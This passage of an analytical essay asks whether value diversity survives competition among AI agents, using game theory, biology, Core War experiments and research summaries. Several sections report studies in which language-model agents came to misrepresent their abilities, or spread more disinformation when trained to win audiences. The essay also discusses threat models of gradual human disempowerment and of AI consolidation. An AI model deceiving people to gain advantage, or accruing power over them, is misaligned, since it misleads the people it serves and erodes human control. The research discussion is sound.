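Other benefits vary with the number of powerholders in a similar way. If everyone values a shared good a millionth as much as their favourite private project, about a million people must contribute before a joint deal is worthwhile. Disagreement among equals also improves people's thinking about their values, though most of that gain comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred.

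Forethought then adds destroyers, and a single one is enough to reduce the value of the future to zero. These might be locust-like agents that start a wasteful race through space, or agents that trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space. The following figures come from working through the model with bodhisattvas and rivals each set at one in 10,000.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | Destroyers one in a million | Destroyers one in 10,000 |
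|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | almost 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | 0% |

Forethought's self-described wild guess is that the rate of destroyers is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. If so, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm after that. Forethought puts the best number overall at 10,000 to a million, because it thinks a single agent probably could not destroy so much alone. Others would anticipate the danger and could demand verifiable commitments before letting a suspect leave the solar system. The estimates are very sensitive to these guesses, and Forethought suspects that the true optimum is higher. The estimates are much stronger evidence that a handful of powerholders is too few than they are for any particular maximum.

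### Policing and the danger of concentrated control

Effective policing would allow far more agents to coexist. If it stopped 99 of every 100 destroyers, a population a hundred times larger would carry the same risk. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom also argues that the world would need stronger global governance, because states may have their own reasons to use destructive weapons or to refuse to police their citizens.

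Such a system carries the same risk of tyranny that Carlsmith saw in limits on locust-like agents. Even without a tyrant, an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unusual ways of life. Whether the protection is worth this danger depends heavily on how common destroyers are. Suppose one destroyer is enough to ruin everything, and an authority would stop them all but has a 20 percent chance of permanently imposing its own values. If each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of being a destroyer, the chance of at least one destroyer is 63 percent, so the authority is a much smaller risk. If each agent's chance is only one in 100,000, the risk from destroyers falls to about 1 percent, and the risk from the authority is about 20 times as large.

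Waiting to find out is also risky because, as Bostrom points out, a surveillance system takes years to build, while the warning before it is needed could be as short as hours or days. Governments could build one and leave it mostly unused, but any later regime could switch it on.

The case for policing is strongest when its scope is narrow. Bostrom's argument supports the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but gives no reason to control other parts of agents' lives. Inspectors can look for weapons of mass destruction without changing an agent's value cost, but if they judge its goals, they can remove the diversity they are supposed to protect. Keeping the scope narrow is difficult because cameras good enough to find a hidden weapon will also record nearly everything else.

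Several agents could share control of the inspectors. If seven of ten had to approve any use of force, no single agent could turn the inspectors on the rest, but any four could block action against a destroyer. If three were enough, the inspectors could act faster, but three conspirators could use them against everyone else. The agents would have reason to require fewer approvals if weapons worked within minutes, since there would be no time to collect seven.

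## How agents lose ground without being attacked

An agent with perfect defences keeps everything it has, but its share of the total shrinks whenever others grow faster. Suppose two agents start with 100 units each, and one stays at 100 while the other doubles its holdings every ten years. After a century the second agent has 102,400 units, and the first agent's share has fallen from a half to about a tenth of one percent.

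How bad this is depends on what the agent values. An agent that wants to keep one valley unchanged has lost nothing, but one that wants as much of the universe as possible to contain happy people has lost nearly all of what it might have had. Real defences are also imperfect, and a rival that keeps growing may become large enough to break them.

### How long a fixed cost ratio lasts

An agent can hold out against an attacker that will spend everything as long as k(1 − c) is at least r. If the rival's resources grow faster than the agent's by a rate g each year, r rises steadily and the defence fails after

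years = ln(k(1 − c)/r) ÷ g

The figures here are illustrative and don't come from a published result. With c = 0.2, r = 1 and a growth gap of 2 percent a year, a defence with a k of 3 lasts about 44 years and one with a k of 30 lasts about 159. Making defence ten times stronger adds only 115 years, whatever its starting strength, because the rival's growth compounds. When the defence with a k of 30 fails, the agent holds 4 percent of the two agents' combined resources.

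The gap in growth may come from the agent's values. Suppose resources invested in growth return 10 percent a year, and both agents can switch those resources to fighting if war comes. An agent with a value cost of 0.2 invests only 80 percent of its resources, so it grows at 8 percent a year, compared with 10 percent for a rival that invests everything.

| Value cost (c) | Growth gap per year | Years until defence fails, k = 3 | Years until defence fails, k = 30 |
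|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 8 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 44 | 159 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99 | 330 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 209 | 670 |

An agent with k = 3 gains more time by cutting its value cost from 0.2 to 0.05 than by making its defence ten times stronger. It therefore has a reason to trim its values a little more each year as long as growth continues.

The agent is safe if its defence lasts until growth ends. With a gap of 2 percent and c = 0.2, it needs a k of about 9 if growth stops after one century, but about 504 if growth stops after three centuries. Assadi points out that income per person must eventually stop rising if a fixed stock of resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth.

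The cost ratio k might also rise as both sides grow. If k starts at 3 and rises by 1 percent a year, the defence lasts 88 years instead of 44. If k rises by 2 percent or more a year, the defence never fails. Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model includes an extreme case, in which a defender that can cover every point is safe from an attacker of any size. Growth also doesn't make a rival more dangerous if it attacks only for profit.

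Growth can also come in bursts. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to 95 percent. That country would have 19 times the resources of everyone else combined. With a value cost of 0.2, the others would need a k of about 24 even if they defended one another perfectly.

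### Farmers and foragers

In Assadi's account, the farmers who displaced foragers first outgrew them and then used force. Even a small difference in growth rate would have been enough over thousands of years. If a population grows 0.1 percentage points faster than its neighbour each year, its size relative to that neighbour increases about 150-fold in 5,000 years.

Assadi argues that nobody chose farming and that Stone Age people could not coordinate to prevent it, and therefore rejects the writer Jared Diamond's description of it as "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi cites a 1991 study for the claim that farmers displaced foragers, but calls the account only a plausible interpretation of such results. Assadi also does not estimate how many foragers died, moved away or became farmers. The case therefore illustrates how one group's growth can displace another's way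 of life, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens.

The remote Andaman Islanders, Assadi's exception, kept their way of life even though their share of the world's population must have shrunk enormously as farming societies multiplied elsewhere. Those societies eventually built ships that could reach the islands. An agent that relies on a high k may face the same problem if a growing rival spends part of its wealth on better ways to attack. Some Andamanese still live as foragers, so distance alone cannot explain their survival. Restraint by more powerful neighbours may be part of the reason.

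### Being outgrown and changing to keep up

A band of foragers that dies out and a band that takes up farming both leave one fewer foraging band in the world. In the second case, however, the people survive. The same is true of AI agents. A rival can outgrow an agent whose values stay the same, or the agent can change its own values in order to keep up. An agent that has only shrunk still wants what it always wanted, and might recover if conditions improve. An agent that has rewritten its values may be rich and secure, but it no longer has any reason to restore them. (Attackers might also alter an agent's values by breaking into its systems.)

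Assadi suggests that digital minds under competition might become more focused, enjoy work more or grow more afraid of failing at it, and lose traits that no longer helped, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't make them more productive. Strong defence helps an agent avoid such changes only if the agent trusts it enough to stop trying to keep up with its competitors.

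Selection can transform a population even if none of its members changes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes markets of 20 agents that all ran the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered a multiplication problem with five-digit numbers. New agents with slightly altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced those that ran out of money.

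In one market, each agent earned 100 units per answer and lost 500 if it was wrong. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, agents also earned 100 units per answer and lost nothing for wrong ones, but they paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that they produced. At the start, a typical agent used 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10 percent. Accuracy fell even though nobody had penalised it, because agents need to write out their working to get such problems right.

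The agents did not know there was a market, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have adapted on purpose. The market that charged for tokens also eliminated most of the original variety. In eight of its ten runs, every agent remaining at the end descended from a single founder. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random at about the same rate, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lines survived. No agent could attack another in either market, so even an unlimited k would not have saved any of the agents that were removed.

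Agents can also change themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents competing for contracts reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. But more deception does not always help. In bidding tests without self-revision, *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that explicit permission to deceive made agents' bids more deceptive but no more successful. One group of strong models won 80 percent of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66 percent when they allowed it.

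Sometimes agents give up their differences without any competition. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had language-model agents discuss a contested policy over repeated rounds. Agents running GPT-4.1 stayed in separate camps, those running Claude Sonnet 5 partly did, and those running GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 abandoned their camps. An opinion assigned by a prompt is probably much easier to change than a goal instilled by training. Still, the result suggests that a population of agents could lose some of its diversity through conversation, and that the loss would depend on which models the agents run.

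### Winning customers, votes and attention

In a market, a rival can take an agent's customers without touching its property. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win such contests. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

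The table shows results for the version with comments. The gain is how many percentage points the trained model scored above an even split against its untrained self. The last two columns give the share of messages that an AI checker flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task and model | Gain in points | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
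|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama, which won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation.

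The best-known figures from the experiment overstate the link between success and deception in sales. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the numbers come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3 percent gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of personality, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

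The gain in persuasiveness does seem real. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches from the untrained and trained Llama models, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. If each seller's income determined how many customers it could reach in the next round, that margin would make the trained seller about 12 times as large as its rival after ten rounds.

Most of this advantage did not require lying. The checker flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama model's sales pitches as false. Even if every one of those had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain less than half of the 5.9-point gain. A seller could therefore train its model the same way, discard the false pitches and keep most of the benefit. The checker missed two of ten cases of deception that people confirmed, and it may also miss subtler exaggeration. But these results suggest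 that a seller can stay honest and lose little of the advantage if it deliberately checks for deception.

That cost probably rises when profits are thin. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put simulated sellers under financial pressure from higher fees, debt or a price war. A system of warrants, which made honesty cheaper for sellers than deception, nearly eliminated deception under higher fees or debt. In a price war, deception was about as common with warrants as in markets that relied on reputation alone.

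### Refusing to trade with selfish agents

Agents whose values slow their growth might protect their share by denying selfish rivals something they need. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a game in which AI farmers grow either hops or barley and must trade to make beer. Each farmer then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in more farms. If both trade equally often, a farmer that gives away half its beer expands half as fast as one that invests it all. In simulations with language-model agents, generous farmers that traded with everyone soon disappeared.

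Farmers that shared and refused to trade with selfish ones lasted longer. A simple version with two types shows why they need to be numerous. Let p be the fraction of farmers that share, and s the fraction of their beer that they give away. If sharers trade only with one another, they expand at a rate proportional to p(1 − s), and selfish farmers at a rate proportional to 1 − p. The sharers gain ground when

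p > 1/(2 − s)

Refusing to trade hurts enforcers more than it hurts their rivals unless enforcers make up a large enough share of the population. That share is more than two thirds if they give away half their beer, and more than 56 percent if they give away a fifth. This helps explain why, in the simulations, the strictest enforcers sustained sharing for a long time but collapsed quickly once selfish farmers became established.

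Chassang's most successful farmers shared with humans, and excluded farmers who did not, only while the sharers formed a large enough majority. When outnumbered, they behaved like everyone else and so did not fall behind. This strategy is a conditional form of postponing values, and humans receive little or nothing while the sharers are outnumbered. It also requires farmers to see one another's principles before trading. Farmers in the simulation revised their principles after each round, and commitments to humans could gradually merge with aims such as growth. The sharers therefore had to guard against changes in their own principles as well as against faster-growing rivals.

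### When people fall behind

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this kind of argument to humanity as a whole. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers and human oversight will lose to firms that do not. People would then lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces.

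Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea however much it harmed people. States would need their citizens less, as Dafoe also argued. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to one that lives on oil revenue and has less reason to answer to its population. A state whose police and army were machines would also have less to fear from protests or officers who refuse orders.

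These systems may fail to correct one another. Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state when the state no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen without any AI seeking power.

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich or become richer while their share of influence shrinks, as happens to the agent with perfect defences. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment does not by itself lead to absolute disempowerment, because people who still own enough land and energy do not need to buy them at the new prices.

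*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply, is mainly about ownership. Even if people earn no wages, some will still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to subsistence because the systems are easily copied, and governments could tax whatever was left.

Saving and taxes can determine whether AI systems overtake people. Suppose people own 95 percent of all capital and AI systems control the rest for their own purposes. Both earn 10 percent a year, but people spend three percentage points of that and AI systems reinvest everything. The AI systems would catch up in about a century. If a government took half of the AI systems' income and gave it to people, AI-controlled capital would grow at only 5 percent and fall further behind. The reply therefore works if people keep control of the tax system, which Kulveit and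 colleagues expect them to lose.

The same reply argues that the most convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. There are perhaps a few dozen leaders of the main states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they could see the danger coming, and they would have strong selfish reasons to agree on a way to avoid it. Its guess is that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Even if this is right, it gives little reason to expect diverse values to survive, because a few dozen people hold only a small part of today's range of values.

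Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process or send countries along different paths. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but a country that restricts AI may grow more slowly than one that does not. It therefore needs either an agreement with its rivals or defences strong enough to keep it safe if it falls behind.

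Much of the dispute depends on whether people must give up resources once to keep control of AI, or continually. Suppose one of two equal companies gives up a fifth of its resources to make its AI trustworthy, and then grows as fast as its rival. Its share of their combined resources falls to 44 percent and stays there. If human oversight instead makes it fall another 2 percent behind its rival every year, its share is 12 percent after a century and still shrinking. A single sacrifice could be enough if the AI then acts as quickly as any competitor and the owners decide only how to use the profits. Requiring people to understand and approve each important decision would slow the company's growth every year.

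## What evolution shows about diversity under competition

Living things have competed for food, light and space for billions of years, often close to starvation, and no single species has displaced all the others. This seems to contradict the story of Alexander's rats, whose island ended up with only one way of life. But the survival of many species supports value diversity only if whatever causes it would also protect an agent that spends resources on something other than survival.

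### Hawks and doves

Animals of the same species often fight without using their most dangerous weapons. In many snake species, males wrestle without biting, and mule deer bucks hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its side. The usual explanation was that this restraint preserves the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) showed that it can also benefit the individual.

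The hawk-dove game is the simplest version of their idea. Two animals meet over a prize worth V, measured in offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs it C. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. Two hawks have equal chances, so each gains (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves gain V/2 each. If hawks make up a fraction p of the population, the two types do equally well when

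p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2, which gives p = V/C

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) derived this result in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. With V = 4 and C = 10, hawks settle at 40 percent of the population. When they are rarer than that, they mostly meet doves and their share grows, but above 40 percent they injure one another often enough that it shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a type's success depends on how common it is.

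| Injury cost (C), with V = 4 | Hawks | Average gain per animal per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10% | 1.8 |

When injuries are more severe, doves make up a larger share of the population because only hawks get injured. Fights also become so much rarer that total damage falls, from 3.2 units per meeting when C is 5 to 0.4 when C is 40.

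The injury cost is different from the cost ratio k. Doves have no defences, and they survive because the aggressors injure one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) lists the game's assumptions. Both fighters are equally likely to get hurt, a dove always retreats in time, two doves share the prize, and animals meet at random without knowing which type they face. For AI agents, the doubtful assumption is that a dove can retreat without losing anything, because an agent that would lose the computers it runs on cannot retreat safely. If the prize is worth V units, an injury takes away C units, and a retreating dove loses L units that it already had, the hawks' share rises to V/(C − 2L). With V = 4 and C = 10, a loss of 2 raises it from 40 to 67 percent, and a loss of 3 eliminates the doves.

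Maynard Smith and Price also simulated animals that could respond to what an opponent did. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, and each dangerous blow had a 10 percent chance of causing such an injury. In a population of hawks, a hawk averaged −19.5 points, while a "mouse", which flees from the first dangerous blow, averaged +19.5. The stable strategy was the "retaliator", which fights harmlessly unless its opponent escalates, in which case it fights back. In a population of retaliators, a retaliator averaged 29 points and a hawk −18.1.

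Mice did as well as retaliators there, because nobody attacked them. But once mice exceeded 7 percent of the population, a type that occasionally attacked to see whether its opponent would hit back did best. An agent that puts nothing into defence can therefore live safely among armed but peaceful neighbours, but only while undefended agents are rare.

Hawks won when the chance of injury per blow was raised to 90 percent, which rewards whoever strikes first. They also won when retreat was penalised as heavily as injury, as it would be for an animal whose whole reproductive success depended on a single fight. Both conditions resemble the race between two AI agents in which one successful attack decides the outcome. The simulation supports restraint mainly where decisiveness is low and a loser can try again.

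Real contests are rarely between equals. Maynard Smith and Parker considered animals that can tell which of them arrived first. If C is greater than V, the rule "fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the latecomer" is stable and displaces the mixture of hawks and doves. Nobody gets hurt, so the average gain is 2 instead of 1.2. (The opposite rule, under which owners always give way, is also stable in the model.) AI agents might come to respect one another's property in the same way, without an enforcer or any special advantage for defence. Fights break out again if the contestants are unsure who owns the resource or if nobody owns it yet.

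When neither side can injure the other, the side willing to hold out longer wins. Maynard Smith and Price proved that no single level of persistence is stable, because a slightly more persistent animal would always beat it. In the stable population, the chance that an animal will hold out until it has lost x is e^(−x/V), where V is the value of the prize. Variety in persistence is therefore unavoidable, but it doesn't benefit the contestants, because together they lose V on average.

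### Bacteria on plates and in flasks

In 2002, biologists used three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to test how variety survives. One strain produced a toxin, one was sensitive to it, and one was resistant. The producers killed the sensitive strain. The resistant strain grew about 1.9 times as fast as the producers, because making the toxin slowed the producers' growth. But in liquid the resistant strain grew only about 0.6 times as fast as the sensitive one, because the changes that kept the toxin out also interfered with feeding. Each strain therefore beat one of the others and lost to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

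The biologists grew some of the bacteria on plates. Every day they copied the pattern of colonies to a fresh plate by pressing the old plate and then the new one onto the same piece of velvet. All three strains were still abundant after a week, or about 66 generations. Patches of one strain advanced into patches of another and lost ground to the third. In shaken flasks, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. The same happened on plates when the biologists mixed the strains by pressing down several times at different angles, so the loss of diversity was due to mixing rather than to the liquid.

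A computer simulation showed the likely sequence in a mixed population. The toxin reaches the sensitive bacteria everywhere and kills them. Making the toxin still slows the producers' growth, but it no longer kills any competitors. The resistant strain, slowed only by its resistance, then outgrows the producers and becomes the only strain left.

*Spatial structure*, a review of microbial ecology, explains why rare toxin producers do badly in a mixture. Any space they clear is open to all competitors, including those that used no resources to make the toxin. On a surface, producers clear the space next to them and move into it themselves.

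AI agents on a shared network may be closer to the flask, because malicious software can reach a distant target as easily as a near one. Separate networks would make conditions more like those on the plate. The experiment lasted only a week, partly because new resistant mutants had begun to arise from the sensitive strain.

The strongest fighter does not always win in such a cycle. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes three engineered strains that each made a different toxin, and the weakest came to dominate. A weak attacker leaves its victims alive, and those victims kill the strain that would otherwise kill the attacker. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* reports that such cycles are widespread among microbes but seem rare in animals.

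### Defences that protect neighbours

Some bacteria break down a toxin, which also protects whatever grows nearby, while bacteria that are merely resistant to it protect only themselves. Kelsic, Zhao and colleagues observed this shared protection in soil bacteria and then modelled its effects in *Counteraction of antibiotic production and degradation stabilizes microbial communities* (2015).

Their main model has three species and three toxins. Species 1 kills species 2, which kills species 3, which kills species 1. Each species also breaks down the toxin that would otherwise protect it from its own killer. When species 1 becomes common, for instance, it removes the toxin that species 2 uses against species 3, so species 3 multiplies and kills more of species 1. Any species that grows too common thus helps its own enemy, and the three can coexist even when completely mixed and despite large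 differences in growth rate.

The community was most stable when the toxins were strong and the species broke them down at an intermediate rate. If breakdown was too weak, it helped only the species doing it, and the community collapsed as in the flask. If it was too strong, the toxins hardly mattered, and the fastest-growing species took over. AI agents that publish software repairs would protect their neighbours much as these species do by breaking down toxins. In this model, though, when shared defence is nearly perfect, slow growers end up like the agent whose defences never fail but whose share keeps shrinking.

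Only a few combinations of strains can coexist stably. Athreya, Gokhale and Verma (2025), in *Coexistence rules for small, antagonistically interacting microbial communities*, searched every possible small community in a version of the same model. With one toxin, no mixed community of up to four strains had a stable balance. With three strains and three toxins, 14 of the 6,864 possible communities did when producing and breaking down toxins placed a relatively small burden on the strains, and only 3 did when the burden was larger. The search left out communities that persist through regular cycles, so it may undercount those that can coexist. Space again made coexistence easier. One producer, one sensitive strain and one strain that breaks down the toxin could not coexist when mixed, but they could in simulations on a grid, across a wide range of conditions.

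Without a third party, toxins often have the opposite effect. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* found that in many pairs of soil bacteria, the strain that started out more common won. The same happens with two AI agents when m is above 1. Kelsic and colleagues' model suggests that a third agent can stabilise such a contest, but only if its defences happen to protect the right neighbour.

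### Millidge's case for competition

In a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used evidence of this kind against "Meditations on Moloch". The oceans contain an enormous variety of plankton, even though plankton live on sunlight in nearly uniform water and compete intensely. If competition erased differences, one super-plankton should have replaced all the others.

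Millidge gives several reasons for this. Extra investment in one ability brings diminishing returns. Organisms have limited energy, so none can be best at everything. Every new species creates openings for others. When one species becomes very common, selection favours others that specialise in countering it, which Millidge compares to a coalition forming against a would-be ruler.

Humans evolved under the same harsh competition, Millidge argues, yet they are often kind to one another. Friendship and affection help groups cooperate, and a cooperating group can defeat people who fight alone. Anger and envy help people punish cheats and keep anyone from becoming too powerful. Many other animals seem to have similar drives. Human societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism, which help large numbers of people work together. Millidge thinks societies of AI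 agents might develop something similar, but only under certain conditions.

| Condition for cooperative values | What may be different for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power, so coalitions can restrain any one of them | Gaps in capability may become very large |
| Both sides can gain from dealing with each other | Long-lived agents that each pursue a single goal may have little to trade |
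| Agents need ways to prevent cheating and deception | Agents may read one another's minds so well that cheating disappears, along with the values that guard against it |
| Agents remember past dealings and expect to meet again | AI agents may do better than people |
| Agents can communicate well | AI agents may do better than people |
| Agents cannot calculate everything, so they follow rules such as "do not steal" | Agents may work out each time whether stealing pays |

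AI agents might merge instead of trading. Millidge compares this to single cells joining to form animals, and thinks it very possible that everything would end up in one mind. Such a mind would need values that persuaded others to join, so its values might be a blend of its members' values. That would be more appealing than conquest by an agent that wants paperclips, but it would still leave only one agent.

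Equal power is probably the hardest condition to meet, because it is unlikely to last when m is above 1, and cooperative values may not have time to evolve before it ends. Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than each of the others but weaker than all of them combined, and expects coalitions to matter most when this is the case.

Readers who replied to the talk questioned whether cooperation among AI agents would include what people care about. One wrote that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend from acting like a friend because it is useful. An agent that only acts like a friend will turn on its ally when circumstances change. A third observed that human goodness evolved among people of similar power, and that humans have treated weaker species far worse. A defender of the talk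 accepted that competition does not reliably produce goodness, and that AI agents might cooperate without including people. Millidge's claim is then only that competition can produce goodness, and human evolution is the one known example.

### Whether varied strategies protect any particular value

Even where competition preserves variety, the surviving types may differ only in how they compete. Maynard Smith and Parker noted that a hawk share of 40 percent can mean either that 40 percent of the animals always fight or that every animal fights 40 percent of the time. In the second case, the population has two strategies but only one type of animal.

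Suppose half the doves in the hawk-dove game spend 0.1 units per meeting on art, with V = 4 and C = 10. An ordinary dove gains about 1.2 units per meeting and an artistic one about 1.1. If offspring are proportional to gains, only about 1 percent of doves are still artistic after 50 generations. The population still has about 40 percent hawks and 60 percent doves, so frequency-dependent selection has preserved both strategies without protecting art.

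The same problem arises in Kelsic and colleagues' model. A slow-growing species can survive among its rivals there, but not alongside a variant that makes and breaks down the same toxins and grows slightly faster because it has dropped some useless activity. Nothing in the model holds the variant back, so it replaces its parent. Similarly, if an agent has values that slow its growth, those values can disappear because its own descendants abandon them, even if no rival defeats it.

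Traits that put an organism at a disadvantage can last when they also bring a large enough benefit. The resistant bacteria grew much more slowly than the sensitive ones, but they survived the toxin. If Millidge is right, kindness survived for a similar reason, because it made groups stronger. That gives some reason to hope that values that help agents cooperate will last, but little reason to hope the same for a wish to protect wild animals or to leave a galaxy untouched. The human example also involves a selection effect, because people judge the products of evolution using values that evolution and culture gave them, so they were likely to approve of some of the results.

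If the doves could copy their goals exactly, as AI agents may be able to, the artistic ones would have only artistic offspring. They would still decline relative to the ordinary doves already in the population, but frequency-dependent selection could protect them if they were the only agents using their strategy. A value could then survive by being attached to a useful strategy that no other agent copied, though strategy-stealing would end this protection.

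### Programs that fight in Core War

In experiments with language models, competition can act on strategies much faster than it does in nature. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory. The warriors take turns running one instruction each. Any warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, so it can plant an instruction that makes an opponent crash. Some warriors scatter these instructions throughout the memory, some search for an opponent before attacking, and some keep copying themselves.

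The team, from MIT and the company Sakana AI, had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write and modify warriors. In each round, the system repeatedly picked a warrior, had the model change it, and tested the result in battle. Warriors earned a higher score for surviving and for outlasting the others. The system kept the best warrior of each kind, defined by how many processes it started and how much memory it used. Each round's champion then joined the opponents that the next champion had to beat.

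Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Before evolution, the model's warriors each beat 1.7 percent of them on average. Afterward, 96 percent of the human-written warriors lost to or tied with at least one of the resulting specialists. But a typical specialist beat or tied only 28 percent, so most had adapted to one opponent and did poorly against the others.

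Warriors that faced a growing list of past champions became more versatile. One beat 80 percent of the human-written warriors and tied another 4 percent. Kumar and colleagues ran the process 96 times from different starting warriors and compared how the champions performed against 317 human-written opponents. Over the rounds, champions from separate runs became more alike in which opponents they could beat, but not in their code. This convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. The trend implies that it would take an exponentially large number of rounds to complete.

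The result fits the idea that rivals with different origins can end up competing in similar ways. It doesn't show whether they would keep different goals, because every warrior had the same objective from the start, however much their code differed.

The experiment also suggests that memory can weaken one source of diversity. When each new warrior faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77 percent. Unlike bacteria, AI agents could keep records of every attack they had faced and train against all of them, so the cycles that preserve diversity among bacteria might be much rarer among AI agents.

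Other recent contests have pitted strategies written by language models against one another. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Dharna, Lu and Clune, in which models wrote strategies for a pursuit game and for attacking and defending a language model. Bachrach and colleagues did something similar with checkers that year. Selection in these contests favours whatever wins, as it does with the persuasive messages in "Moloch's Bargain". The markets run by Pilgrim and colleagues came closer to measuring what competition eliminates, but their agents could not attack one another.

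None of these studies both varies how hard it is to attack and measures which goals survive. Kelsic and colleagues varied the strength of toxins and of the defence against them, but bacteria have no goals in the relevant sense. Core War could be adapted for a direct test. Some warriors would have to use every fifth turn for a calculation that doesn't help them survive, a value cost of 0.2. Experimenters could then vary how many times an attacker must write to a memory cell to destroy its contents, which would act like changing k. Counting the warriors that still did the calculation after many rounds would show how easy defence has to be for such an activity to last. A second version, in which the language model could delete the calculation, would show how many warriors lost the calculation without being defeated.

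## What the survival of states shows

States have fought over land for thousands of years, and some have put far more of their wealth into armies than others. If easy defence protects states that spend their wealth on other things, less militarised states should have lasted longer when conquest was hard. Testing this requires measuring how hard conquest was, and political scientists have argued for decades about how to do that.

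### Measuring how hard conquest was

Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 definition of the balance between attack and defence is close to k. It compares what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory with what the defender has spent on its forces. They apply it to one pair of states at a time and assume that both use their weapons as well as possible. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, argues that how armies use their forces matters more than technology. If he is right, two wars with identical weapons could have very different values of k.

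Jonathan Shimshoni raised a similar objection, arguing that creative commanders can almost always find a way to make attack succeed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) replies that this confuses an advantage for one state with an advantage for attack in general. Tanks supposedly favoured attack in the 1930s, but few military leaders outside Germany had realised it. By the 1970s NATO and the Warsaw Pact both relied on tanks, and analysts thought defence had the advantage between them. An AI agent that discovers a new form of attack would likewise be stronger for a while, but k would stay lower only if attack still had the advantage after rivals had copied the method and adjusted their defences.

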